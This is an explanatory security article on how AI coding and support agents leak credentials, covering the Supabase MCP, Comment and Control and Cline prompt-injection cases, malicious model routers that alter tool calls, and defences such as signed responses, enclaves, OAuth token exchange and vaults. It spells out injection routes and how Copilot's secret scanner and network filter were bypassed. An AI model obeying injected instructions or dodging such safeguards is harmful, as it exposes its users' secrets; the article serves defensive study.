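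### Access that outsiders lack, and the Supabase demonstration

The ticket agent is worth attacking because it is allowed to see every customer's record, while a customer is allowed to see only their own. The integration code could remove this difference by limiting each run to the record of the customer who sent the ticket, so that a misled agent couldn't reveal anyone else's.

In mid-2025, a team called General Analysis demonstrated a prompt injection attack using the MCP server from Supabase, which provides databases for applications. The server lets an agent query those databases. In Willison's account, a developer asks the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket, written by an attacker, tells the agent to read a private table of integration tokens and add its contents to the ticket as a new message. The agent can do both, so the attacker can then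 read the tokens in their own support thread.

Supabase's databases can apply row-level security, which controls which table rows each user can see. The agent connected with the service role credential, which is exempt from those rules. General Analysis wrote that this role "bypasses" all row-level protections. Supabase objected that MCP doesn't bypass anything, that the rules remained fully enforced, and that the server was operating at a higher privilege. The two descriptions agree about what happened. Supabase's point matters for deciding which component was at fault, but the rules would not have protected the tokens from this agent.

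The demonstration also combines the two attacks on the hypothetical firm. The attacker uses the agent's database key, without stealing it, to obtain keys for other services. These are bearer credentials, so the attacker could keep using them after the developer closed Cursor.

Supabase said in September 2025 that nobody had reported a customer losing data this way. It had already wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands embedded in the data, tested those warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous content. It concluded that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it", and advised developers never to connect an agent directly to production data (the live data of a running application). Supabase also conceded that many people who build applications with AI have no separate development database, so those who most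 need this advice will find it hard to follow.

### Ways out, and Comment and Control

Removing the agent's ability to send data out would stop the attack even if the model obeyed the attacker. Supabase offers a read-only mode, which Willison says removes one part of the trifecta because the agent can no longer write the stolen tokens into a ticket. Supabase recommends this mode as a default in its later documentation, but developers have to turn it on by adding a setting to the server's address.

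An agent with read-only access to one service can still leak that service's data if it can also send email or open web pages. Willison notes that most attacks of this kind rely on a combination of several MCP servers. Supabase still regards prompt injection as its main concern in read-only mode. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Cross mentions, showed that indirect injection could extract data without any action by the user.

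Stolen data sometimes leaves through the agent's normal output. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) demonstrated this in April against three agents that work on GitHub. All three ran in automated jobs on GitHub's computers, read text that outsiders could write, and had access to credentials. Security researcher Aonan Guan found the first flaw, then worked with researchers from Johns Hopkins University on the other agents.

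Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. It inserted the pull request's title directly into the model's instructions and didn't restrict the tools the model could use. Guan wrote a title that led the agent to list the running programs together with their environment variables, which included an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token. The agent then published them as a security finding in a comment on the pull request. They also appeared in the job's log, where an attacker could collect them less conspicuously.

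Google's Gemini CLI Action responds to issues, the public reports in which people describe bugs or request features. Instructions in an issue's title and comments led it to post its own Gemini API key as a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot agent was better protected. It removed sensitive variables before running commands, scanned its changes for secrets, and could connect only to approved addresses. Guan hid the instructions in a part of an issue that GitHub doesn't display, so a maintainer who assigned the issue to Copilot saw only an innocent request. The attack then got past each protection:

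- Copilot removed the variables only from the command it ran. Its parent program and an MCP server still had them, and the command could read theirs.
- The secret scanner looked for the recognisable beginnings of keys, which the agent had disguised by re-encoding the text.
- The network filter allowed connections to GitHub, where the agent had to upload its work anyway. It uploaded the credentials as a file in a pull request, and the attacker could download them.

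The network filter worked as designed and would have stopped an upload to an unknown server, but it couldn't stop one to an approved public website that the attacker also used.

Anthropic rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, paid Guan $100, blocked the command he had used and expanded its documentation. It said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan points out that other commands can read the same information, and recommends listing the tools an agent may use instead of the ones it may not. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. It reopened the case after Guan showed from Copilot's code that the filter was meant to prevent this exposure, and paid $500, but called it a known architectural limitation.

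Guan demonstrated the attacks but doesn't report thefts from real projects. Their reach also depends on how a project is configured. By default, GitHub doesn't give a project's secrets to jobs that run on pull requests from outsiders' copies of the code, though some projects change that. The attacks through issues don't require the attacker to open a pull request.

### Cline, from an issue title to a published release

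Cline is an open-source coding agent with five million installs by its own count. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to sort incoming GitHub issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and the software inserted the issue's title into the model's instructions. The agent could also run commands. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan found that this was enough for an attacker to reach the credentials Cline used to publish its software.

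The maintainers had restricted the job's GitHub token, and the only other secret the agent could reach directly was an Anthropic API key. The publishing tokens were in a separate job that built a test version of Cline every night. The route from the agent's job to that one had five steps.

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title presents the installation of a certain software package as a necessary step before the agent can continue.
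2. The agent installs the package. Installation automatically runs a script inside it, so the model has no chance to inspect what the script does.
3. The script fills the project's cache, a store of files that GitHub keeps so that later jobs run faster. When the cache exceeds 10 GB, GitHub deletes the files that jobs have gone longest without using. The attacker's files then take the place of the ones the nightly job expects.
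4. At about two in the morning, UTC, the nightly job loads those files, which run with that job's access.
5. The attacker's code copies the publishing tokens and sends them out.

The tokens for the nightly version could also publish the main product. Two of the stores that distribute Cline tie each token to a publisher, and both versions had the same publisher. The third, the npm package registry, ties each token to a package, and Cline used one package for both versions. Willison (2026), in a post also called *Clinejection*, stresses that the sorting job and the nightly job cached files under the same name, so an attacker who controlled the first could influence the second. A review that listed only the sorting agent's credentials would have missed this connection.

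Khan tested the opening steps in a copy of the project, using his own API key. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, installed the package in every attempt. This result differs from what its successor's 0% score might suggest. That score came from a test in a constrained environment, while Cline's agent received the outsider's words inside its own instructions and had permission to run commands.

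Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and wrote to Cline several more times but received no substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting job the same day, stopped using the cache in jobs that handled publishing credentials, and said it had replaced the tokens.

Someone had apparently attacked Cline already. Khan found failures in Cline's nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February that showed signs of a cache-poisoning tool he had released. On 10 February an anonymous person wrote to him, claiming to have working credentials for Cline's npm and Open VSX accounts. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token and had found no unauthorised releases.

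Cline had deleted the wrong npm token, and at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the exposed one to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change in the release was a script that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. About eight hours later, Cline published a clean version, withdrew the altered one and revoked the correct token. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that users' data had been exposed.

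The unauthorised release makes the Cline incident a real attack, unlike the Supabase and Comment and Control demonstrations. The evidence that prompt injection started it is circumstantial. Khan calls the issue-sorting job the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. Removing the agent on 9 February closed the route Khan had found, but the stolen token kept working for another eight days because whoever held it didn't need the agent.

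## Third-party model routers that see keys and alter commands

A router is a service that forwards requests and responses between an agent and model providers. Even when the model answers correctly, the router's operator can change the command before it reaches the agent. Unlike Khan's route into Cline, this attack doesn't depend on the model following injected instructions.

### Why people use routers

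A developer can use one router key to access models from many providers and switch to another if one fails. People usually use routers for lower prices, convenient payment and access to models unavailable in their region, according to *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

An employee at the hypothetical firm finds a router that charges half the official price, changes one web address in the ticket agent's settings, and pastes in the router's key. The agent works as before. Most agents allow this. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial router. Of the 25 agents and chat programs where a custom address could apply, 23 accepted one or let users supply their own key.

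### One request, two encrypted connections

TLS (Transport Layer Security) normally encrypts web traffic between two endpoints. With a router in the path, there are two such connections.

1. The agent encrypts its request and sends it to the router, with the router's key in the header.
2. The router decrypts the request, checks the key, chooses a provider and usually replaces the key with one for its own account there.
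3. It opens a second encrypted connection and forwards the request to the provider.
4. The response comes back over the second connection. The router decrypts it, encrypts it again and sends it to the agent.

The encryption works properly on both connections, but the router has the readable text in between. It doesn't have to break in, because the user gave its address as the destination. (An organisation's own gateway has the same view of the traffic, but there the organisation decides who runs it.)

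The firm's router would receive everything the model provider receives, including the tickets, customer 412's record and any key that had ended up in the conversation. It wouldn't normally see the customer-database key, but it could get another customer's record without it. If the router changed the number in "look up customer 412", the integration code would carry out the altered lookup.

Routers also buy access from one another. In *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Crosley (2026) relays the example of a developer who buys from a reseller on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The reseller uses an aggregator, the aggregator uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter calls the company that runs the model. All four can read the text, but the developer's settings show only the reseller.

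### A correct answer, altered on the way back

Luo and colleagues used a bug in Django, a widely used web framework, to show how this attack differs from prompt injection. They asked Claude Code to fix the bug while it was connected to its model through a router they controlled. The model's answer included a line that makes untrusted text harmless before it appears on a web page. The router replaced that line with one that skips this step, which would let an attacker run code in visitors' browsers. Claude Code applied the change. All the tests passed because they checked only whether the program worked, and Claude Code reported a verified fix.

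Luo and colleagues repeated the attack with five models on 12 Django issues, chosen from 18 because a vulnerable edit would fit them. A hidden security check failed in 69% of the altered runs and 10.5% of the unaltered ones. The 69% figure therefore applies only to issues where such an edit is possible. On a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the altered solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakened code.

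The router can also send its altered draft back to the same model, at the user's expense, and have the model rewrite the explanation to match. This roughly doubles the tokens used on that turn, which a customer who watches usage closely might notice. Even a model that resisted every prompt injection would give no protection, because the router alters the response after the model has finished.

### What 428 routers did

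In *Your Agent Is Mine*, published in April 2026, Liu, Shou and colleagues looked for this behaviour in routers that people actually use. They bought access to 28 paid routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted on Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

According to Crosley, the researchers opened an account at each router, ran a coding agent through it inside a sandbox and let the agent carry out every tool call that came back. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it changed a tool call to use a command or software package under an attacker's control. They also sent Amazon cloud credentials through the routers and monitored whether anyone used them.

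| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Injected malicious code into a tool call | 1 | 8 |
| Injected it only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted Amazon credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

The two routers in the second row are also among the eight in the row above. One began altering commands only after 50 requests. The other altered only sessions that appeared to run commands without asking the user, and only in projects written in Rust or Go. A customer who tried either router with a few test requests would have seen nothing wrong. The wallet held less than $50.

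Nine of 428 routers is 2.1%, but this is not an estimate for routers in general. Crosley notes that most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates accounted for most of the free routers, and the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. The paid group is also too small to give a useful rate, because one bad router out of 28 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%, even if the 28 had been a random sample.

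Within the sample, the counts are probably too low. A router would count as clean if the researchers never triggered its malicious behavior, or if it copied credentials without using them. The counts also don't show who was responsible in each case, because a router may pass on a change made by another router behind it.

### Leaked keys and decoy routers

An honest router can expose its customers if it relies on a stolen key or someone else's badly secured server. Liu and colleagues tested both possibilities.

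First, the researchers deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups that router operators use. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and the researchers could see more than seven sessions of OpenAI's Codex. They couldn't always tell from the logs whether a router operator, an unrelated person or a longer chain of resellers had used the key.

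The researchers then set up poorly secured routers as decoys, on 20 domains and 20 network addresses. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other people's agent traffic later began to flow through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. All 440 sessions could run shell commands, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, and 401 ran tool calls without asking for approval. A malicious operator in the same position could have run commands on those users' machines without having to time an attack carefully.

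The users had probably never heard of the decoys. The hypothetical firm could vet the company that sold it access and still not know whose servers handled its tickets.

### Defences on the customer's side

Liu and colleagues also built a malicious router and tried it with four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code. None of the four checked whether a response had been altered. The researchers then used samples they had generated themselves to measure three defences that a customer can install without the provider's help.

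A policy gate blocks commands that download from unapproved addresses or install unapproved packages. It stopped all 1,000 malicious samples and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless ones. But when the attacker knew about the gate and put the malicious file at an approved address, every sample got through. Crosley adds that the gate needs a list of packages as well as addresses, because an attacker can publish a package under a slightly misspelled name on the ordinary registry.

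Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. It flagged 89% of plain alterations, but only about half of those that swapped a package or waited for a trigger. It also wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. When the false alarm rate was held to 1% of harmless calls, it caught 43.5% of plain alterations and almost none of the package swaps.

Customers can use a log of requests and responses to work out afterwards which sessions and credentials passed through a bad router, though the log doesn't prevent attacks. Each entry takes about 1.26 kilobytes.

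In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues studied what agents did after receiving altered responses. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, 100 each for running malicious code, writing faulty code, stealing private data and tampering with software dependencies. They inserted each call into three real bug-fixing tasks, for 1,200 runs per set-up, and tested Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode.

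The table shows the share of malicious calls that each defence blocked in Claude Code, from the crudest alteration to the subtlest.

| What the router did to the response | No added defence | List of approved addresses and packages | Best of four reviewing models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced it with a malicious tool call | 0% | 34.9% | 64.4% |
| Added a malicious call to the genuine ones | 0% | 44.1% | 51.1% |
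| Also rewrote the explanation to match | 0% | 31.1% | 51.8% |
| Regenerated the whole response around the malicious call | 0% | 30.8% | 50.8% |

The other three agents also scored 0% without an added defence, even in modes more restrictive than running everything without asking. Claude Code's planning mode limits the agent to reading files by instructing the model, but the router added its call after the model had finished. Some agents have a built-in automatic review, but the review requests went through the same router. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, in which a person approves actions, so they didn't test whether an attentive user would catch the malicious calls.

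The reviewing models in the table connected directly to their providers, which removed that weakness, but the best of them still missed more than a third of the crudest alterations. They never examined calls that edit existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 samples. Between 9% and 53% of the calls they blocked were legitimate, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. The test used only three tasks and ran each combination once, so the small differences among the last three rows of the table mean little.

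The approved list did far better in Liu's test because every sample there downloaded or installed something. Many of Fu and colleagues' samples wrote faulty code or changed a file, which a list of addresses and packages can't detect.

### Answers, permissions and bills at 20 routers

A router can also give customers less than they paid for without attacking them. In October, Wu and colleagues tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both, and compared them with the official services. They published the results in November.

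To test answer quality, the researchers chose questions that the official model usually got right and cheaper models often got wrong. Seven of the ten low-price routers gave noticeably different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap this large could arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the study doesn't establish that price predicts quality. Claude Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly through the worst router and 100% through the official service.

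The router may have substituted a cheaper model, but extra instructions or different settings could also lower the score. The test can also miss substitution. In a simulation where GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, answered a quarter of the questions meant for Astra, the test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. When Wu and colleagues retested 35 combinations of router and model 11 to 18 days later, seven had gained or lost a warning.

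Four routers returned a total of 30 tool calls even though tools were disabled in the request. The calls named a harmless dummy tool. One router returned 24 of them, and none appeared in the second round. The study couldn't determine whether the routers or the models behind them caused this. An agent that executed every tool call it received would have run these, so the customer's own software has to enforce the restriction.

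Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. In one case, the official service reported 36 tokens and two routers reported 4,416. A hidden block of instructions or false accounting would explain such a surplus. Wu and colleagues could check account balances at six routers, and all six charged exactly the listed price for the tokens they reported. One of the six had reported a large surplus and charged for it, which a customer could not have detected by comparing the bill only with the price list.

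Wu and colleagues found no malicious code in 3,332 responses, but this doesn't contradict the April study. The routers they tested had English interfaces and accepted cards or PayPal. Their requests were simple, contained no credentials, and would not have set off a trigger like the Rust-or-Go one. Even if 2.1% of such routers were malicious, a sample of 20 would include no malicious ones about 65% of the time.

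### Provider-signed responses

None of the customer's defences can prove that a tool call came from the model. Luo and colleagues propose that the provider sign each call with a private key. A small program next to the agent would check the signature with the matching public key before the call runs. Email servers have long used a similar method to show that a message hasn't changed on the way.

A signature on the entire response would fail too often, because honest routers reorder fields and change spacing. Luo and colleagues therefore sign a shorter record:

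b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

Here s is the session, t is the turn within it, q is the request, and c is the list of tool calls and the reason the model stopped. κ puts q and c into a standard form so that harmless reformatting makes no difference, and H computes a hash. The program next to the agent computes the same record from what it received and rejects the response if anything differs. If a router changed 412 to 413, the last hash would change, and if it reused an old signed response, the turn would be wrong.

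The program must also know in advance that the provider signs its responses, because otherwise the router could remove the signature. The user therefore has to get the program and the public key through a channel the router doesn't control.

A valid signature proves that the holder of the signing key issued the tool call in answer to that request, but not that the call is safe. If a malicious ticket made the model look up customer 413, the signature on that lookup would still be valid. The router can also still read signed messages, so Luo and colleagues add optional encryption that hides the message but leaves the model's name readable.

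In tests with the researchers' own signing service, the system rejected every altered response and none of 694 clean ones. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds to model calls that took about 17.8 seconds. The clean responses included some with reordered fields and changed spacing, but none that had been converted between providers' formats, as many routers do.

Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that signed its tool calls, and in November Wu and colleagues wrote that such protection was still unavailable through the ordinary services they had tested. The software vendor Airia says in *your ai gateway is a skeleton key* that Anthropic signs its models' extended thinking, but not their text or tool calls, and that OpenAI doesn't sign responses.

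### Routers in attested hardware

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) presents a design that doesn't need the provider's help. The part of the router that handles readable text runs in an enclave, an isolated area of a computer that even the computer's owner can't inspect or change. The hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement containing a hash of the code in the enclave.

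1. The router's operator publishes the enclave's source code, and the customer reviews it, builds it and notes the resulting hash.
2. Before each session, a small program on the customer's machine asks for an attestation and compares the hashes.
3. If they match, it sends the request over a connection that only the enclave can decrypt. If they don't, it sends nothing.
4. The enclave forwards the request unchanged to one of the addresses fixed in its code, and returns the response unchanged.

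Accounts and billing stay outside the enclave, where the operator sees token counts but no text. In tests, every attack type from the April study worked against an ordinary router but failed against this one.

An attestation proves which code is running, but someone still has to check that the code is trustworthy. Xie and colleagues kept the critical part to 851 lines to make this check practical. When they planted ten faults in it, Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten. The customer also has to trust the model provider, the hardware maker and the authorities that issue web certificates. The operator can still see the size and timing of the encrypted pieces, and Xie and colleagues warn that an observer can reconstruct some text from these.

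The router added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same forwarding code without an enclave added 3.7, so the enclave accounted for about 2 milliseconds. The total added delay rose to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request, and opening a session took another 12.

The router, a prototype on Amazon's cloud, worked with OpenAI, Google and OpenRouter without any changes to their services. But OpenRouter is itself a router that reads the text, so when requests go through it, the attestation covers only the first part of the route. Some commercial gateways already use enclaves, but according to Xie and colleagues, customers can check the enclave only after sending it their text. An operator who profits from reading or altering traffic has no reason to adopt attestation, but a customer can refuse to use a router that doesn't offer it.

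## Keeping keys away from the agent

Even if the hypothetical firm stops using its router, 17 callers will still have copies of the database key. For each credential, the firm can change who it belongs to, what it permits, how long it works and whether the agent can reach it.

### A separate identity for each person and program

The firm starts by giving each of its twelve employees a personal credential and each of its five scripts a service account. It can then trace a suspicious export to one credential and cancel only that one.

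Model providers now encourage this approach. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Authentication* lists three types of key. A personal key acts as its user and stops working when that user leaves the organisation, while a service account key acts as a service account. The oldest type, the workspace key, acts as "no one" and keeps working after its creator leaves. Anthropic now calls workspace keys "legacy" and recommends the other two types.

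Google is making a similar change for its Gemini models. Its standard keys tie a request to a project for billing but don't identify the caller, and Google planned to reject them from September 2026. The replacements, called authorization keys, each belong to a service account, but Google leaves requests made with them out of its usage metrics for service accounts.

People can share the new keys as easily as the old ones. If all five scripts use one service account key, the log again shows one caller. If the ticket agent uses an employee's personal key, a lookup that the employee made by hand looks the same in the log as one that a malicious ticket caused. Even with 17 separate keys, each one may still open the whole database and work for years.

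### Delegated access, from consent to revocation

OAuth can give a credential an owner, a scope and an expiry date. The MCP revision of 28 July 2026, which WorkOS (2026) described as current in September, sets out how remote servers should use OAuth. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, points out that most of the mechanisms predate the revision and that it mainly clarifies which parties should trust each other.

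Suppose the firm puts its customer database behind a remote MCP server and an employee connects the ticket agent to it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the connection works as follows.

1. The agent's MCP client contacts the server without a token. The server refuses, points the client to its authorization server (which handles logins and issues tokens) and should also name the scopes the request needs.
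2. The client opens a browser window at the authorization server. The employee logs in and consents to the access.
3. The authorization server returns a code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client must also present a secret it generated for this login, so somebody who intercepts only the code can't use it.
4. In both requests, the client names the MCP server it wants to reach, so that the authorization server can issue a token for that server alone. This is called audience restriction. The MCP server must reject any token issued for a different destination.
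5. The access token expires, perhaps after an hour.
6. If the client also received a refresh token, it uses that to get a new access token without asking the employee again.
7. When the employee or an administrator revokes the grant, the client can no longer renew its access.

The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) adds a protection for step 6. Some clients, such as many desktop applications, can't keep a permanent secret of their own, so the authorization server must replace their refresh tokens regularly. This limits how long a stolen token is useful.

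Audience restriction works only if the authorization server supports it and the MCP server checks the token's audience. WorkOS notes that clients have been required to request the restriction since June 2025, but that developers still widely omit both this request and the server's check. If the MCP server checks tokens without contacting the authorization server, the client's existing access token can also keep working after revocation until it expires.

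The July revision also addresses a risk that is more common in MCP than in ordinary OAuth. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* explains that one MCP client may use a dozen authorization servers, and an attacker who runs one of them could try to make the client send it a code issued by an honest server. The client must now compare the issuer named in each response with the one it recorded at the start. But if the authorization server doesn't advertise this feature and sends no issuer name, the client proceeds without the check.

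Consent offers little protection if the user agrees to everything, as the Vercel employee did with Context.ai's tool.

### The ban on passing tokens through

The MCP server now has a token from the employee's agent and has to query the database. The specification forbids the simplest method, which is to forward the same token. This is called token passthrough, and the Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* (2025) warn that it can circumvent security controls. If the database accepted the agent's token, anyone who obtained that token could query the database directly and bypass any checks and logging the MCP server applied.

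The MCP server must instead use a separate token, which the database's own authorization server issues. This keeps the two connections apart, but the new token doesn't have to identify the employee. The firm could follow the rule and still have the MCP server use one service account for everybody. The database log would then show one caller, as it did with the shared key.

### Token exchange

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) describes a way to carry the employee's identity through to the database. The MCP server sends the token it received to an authorization server and gets back a new one for the next service, possibly with a narrower scope. In one example, the new token lasts one minute.

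The new token can identify the caller in two ways. With impersonation, it names only the employee, and the database can't tell that an agent is involved. With delegation, it names both the employee and the agent acting for them. For a lookup by the ticket agent, a delegation token might contain:

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Subject | The employee who started the task |
| Actor | The ticket agent |
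| Audience | The customer database |
| Scope | Read delivery status |
| Expiry | One minute from now |

If the database records these entries, the firm can see which person and program a request came from and what authority they had, but not what text the model had read.

When a request passes through several programs, the token can list them all, with the most recent on the outside. The database may use only the most recent program and the token's main entries to decide whether to allow the request. Earlier programs are listed for information.

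Token exchange makes revocation harder because, as Jones and colleagues explain, it is a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. If the firm revokes the employee's original token, tokens already obtained with it may keep working unless the firm's system extends the revocation to them. This could matter if those tokens last a day, but hardly matters if they last a minute. The authorization server should also check which program is requesting the exchange. Otherwise, a thief with one stolen token could exchange it for others.

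Products from different suppliers may record the agent differently. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, an individual's proposal for a new standard, argues that existing standards supply the parts but don't give a consistent way across them to represent an agent acting for a user. The firm should therefore check what its database logs before relying on the actor entry.

### Narrow scopes

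If the ticket agent only answers questions about late parcels, its token should only permit reading delivery information. Then neither a thief who stole the token nor a misled agent could use it to issue refunds.

MCP lets a client start with few permissions and request more later. If the agent tries to issue a refund, the server can refuse and name the missing scope, and the client can ask the employee to approve it. The client should also request the scopes it already had, so that it doesn't lose them. This avoids repeated interruptions, but permissions tend to accumulate. An agent that needed to issue one refund in March might still be able to issue them in December, unless somebody reduced or revoked the grant.

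The starting permissions can also be too broad. If the server doesn't name the scopes a request needs, the client asks for every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to contain only the scopes needed for basic functions, so the permissions are narrow only if the server's developer kept to that minimum.

Services also define scopes in broad categories. Permission to read customer records usually covers every customer, so a narrow scope could prevent refunds but still let the agent read customer 413's address while it answers customer 412.

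### Powers that a token's scope doesn't cover

A local MCP server has two sets of permissions: what its token allows at the outside service, and what the server program can do on the user's computer. Narrowing the token's permissions doesn't affect what the program can do on the computer. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares MCP servers with phone apps, which have to ask for permission while they run and are isolated from one another. MCP servers typically run directly on the user's machine with little or no isolation.

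Li and colleagues scanned the code of 2,562 MCP applications from an online directory for calls to four kinds of resource.

| Resource | Applications that use it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 1,438 | 56% |
| System (starting programs, changing settings) | 1,237 | 48% |
| Files | 613 | 24% |
| Memory | 25 | 1% |

These figures show how many applications use powerful functions, but not how many have more power than they need. A web-search server, for example, needs network access. Li and colleagues found 1,837 such calls in projects with ten or fewer GitHub stars, more than in popular projects, but this could be because most projects have few stars. The file-access tests by Huang and colleagues come closer to measuring excess privileges, but they covered only selected candidates, so nobody has yet measured how common such privileges are across MCP servers.

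*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists excessive permissions among 38 categories of threat to MCP systems. It includes a category only if there was evidence that someone had carried out the attack, in a laboratory or in real use. The list therefore shows that the problem occurs, but not how often.

Before installing a server, a firm can check it for excessive capabilities. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) presents a tool that lists the capabilities it detects in a server and assesses their risk. In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer uses the tool on a new server that reads local financial reports. In another, an engineer uses it to keep over-privileged servers out of a shared codebase. Someone still has to decide which of these capabilities the job requires.

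### Short-lived tokens

Many of the leaked keys that GitGuardian found kept working for years. If a token expires after an hour, a thief who copies it at a random moment during that hour has an average of half an hour to use it.

Half an hour is long enough for some thefts. The intruder who stole Cloudflare's support cases copied them in three minutes. But that intruder had first logged in days earlier, and would have had to keep getting new tokens if each one had lasted only an hour. A thief can get new tokens if they also have the refresh token or control the program that renews access.

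An unattended script can't log in through a browser, so it needs another way to get short-lived tokens. With workload identity federation, the cloud service that runs the script or a company login system issues it a signed identity token. The script sends this token to the model provider, which checks the signature against the customer's rules and returns a short-lived access token. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) announced in June that the method was generally available. OpenAI's *workload identity federation* documentation describes the same approach for its API and a beta version for Codex. For Gemini, Google's *Authentication with OAuth quickstart* describes OAuth as an option for customers who need stricter access controls than an API key provides.

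According to Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation*, the customer can set a token lifetime, r, of between 60 and 86,400 seconds (a day). The default is an hour. If the identity token has j seconds left, the access token lasts for

max(60, min(r, 2j)) seconds

If the identity token has ten minutes left, the access token lasts 20 minutes under the default setting. The limit of 2j stops the access token from long outliving the identity token.

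Making a token short-lived doesn't limit what it can access. By default, Anthropic's short-lived token grants the same access as an API key for the same workspace. OpenAI lets an administrator restrict permissions further for each workload, but this is also optional.

The firm could also gain nothing from switching to federation if somebody leaves the old API key on the server. Anthropic's software libraries check for an API key before they check for federation settings, so the script will silently keep using the old key. The firm has to remove the key and then check which credential the script actually uses. OpenAI's Codex, by contrast, uses federation ahead of any stored key.

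The firm's five scripts may also depend on a long-lived secret to get their identity tokens, because they run on an office server that may have no cloud platform to verify their identity. If they get the tokens from the company login system with a permanent password stored on that server, a thief can steal the password and use it to get new tokens. Anthropic warns that a long-lived secret of this kind can undermine the whole arrangement.

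An agent may be able to reach the short-lived credential too. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's set-ups can read the identity token from a file. If an agent can run commands on the same machine with the same permissions, a malicious instruction could lead it to read that file and exchange the token for the credential.

### Tokens tied to a client's own key

All the tokens described so far are bearer credentials, so a thief can use them until they expire. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes a token that is useless by itself. The client creates a public and private key pair, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. For every request, the client uses the private key to sign a short record containing the request's type and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The service checks the signature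 against the public key.

Someone who finds the token in a log or leaked file can't produce the signature. If the client keeps its private key in storage that prevents copying, even an intruder on the machine can't take it. Requiring the signature could have made tokens like those stolen from Drift unusable elsewhere, provided Salesloft had kept the private keys out of the intruder's reach.

Hostile code running inside the client can still make it sign requests. Fett and colleagues say there is most likely no feasible defence against this at that level except keeping such code out. The code could also prepare signatures with future timestamps and send them to an attacker along with the token, unless the service requires each signature to include a fresh, unpredictable value. An attacker who misleads the agent doesn't need hostile code in the client, because the client signs the agent's tool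 calls as usual.

The July revision of MCP builds on the standard for bearer tokens and doesn't require DPoP. OpenAI offers a related protection for workloads that identify themselves with a digital certificate. These workloads must present both an accepted certificate and their token with each request, so a thief needs more than the token.

### Moving the key into a vault

The model doesn't normally receive the database key, but an agent that can read files may find it in a configuration file. A vault stores the key outside the agent's environment, and a trusted program adds it to each request after the request has left the agent.

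Kenney and colleagues describe how this works in Corvic Security Vault, made by their own company. Each outside service has a connector, a record that contains the service's address, the secret and instructions for attaching it. The agent's code receives only the connector's name. When the code sends a request to the service's address, the vault adds the secret on the way out. It is not supposed to add the secret to requests to any other address.

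On 27 September 2026, they tested the product from inside the restricted environment where the agent's code runs. They wrote down the expected result of each test in advance and used two connectors, one for GitHub and one for FRED, an economic data service.

With the GitHub connector, the agent's code sent a request without a credential, and GitHub still recognised the account. The researchers then searched for the credential in places where the agent's code might find it, including the environment variables, 12 common file locations and the request's headers before it was sent, but did not find it. They also sent requests to services that return whatever they receive, and no credential came back. A request to OpenAI's API, an unrelated destination, returned an error saying that authentication was missing. The researchers also tried two addresses from which programs on rented cloud servers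 can often obtain credentials, and neither responded.

All 16 security tests gave the expected result, but the FRED connector didn't work. FRED rejected the request because the vault's settings put the key in a request header, while FRED expects it in the web address. The researchers counted this as a functional failure rather than a security failure because nothing leaked.

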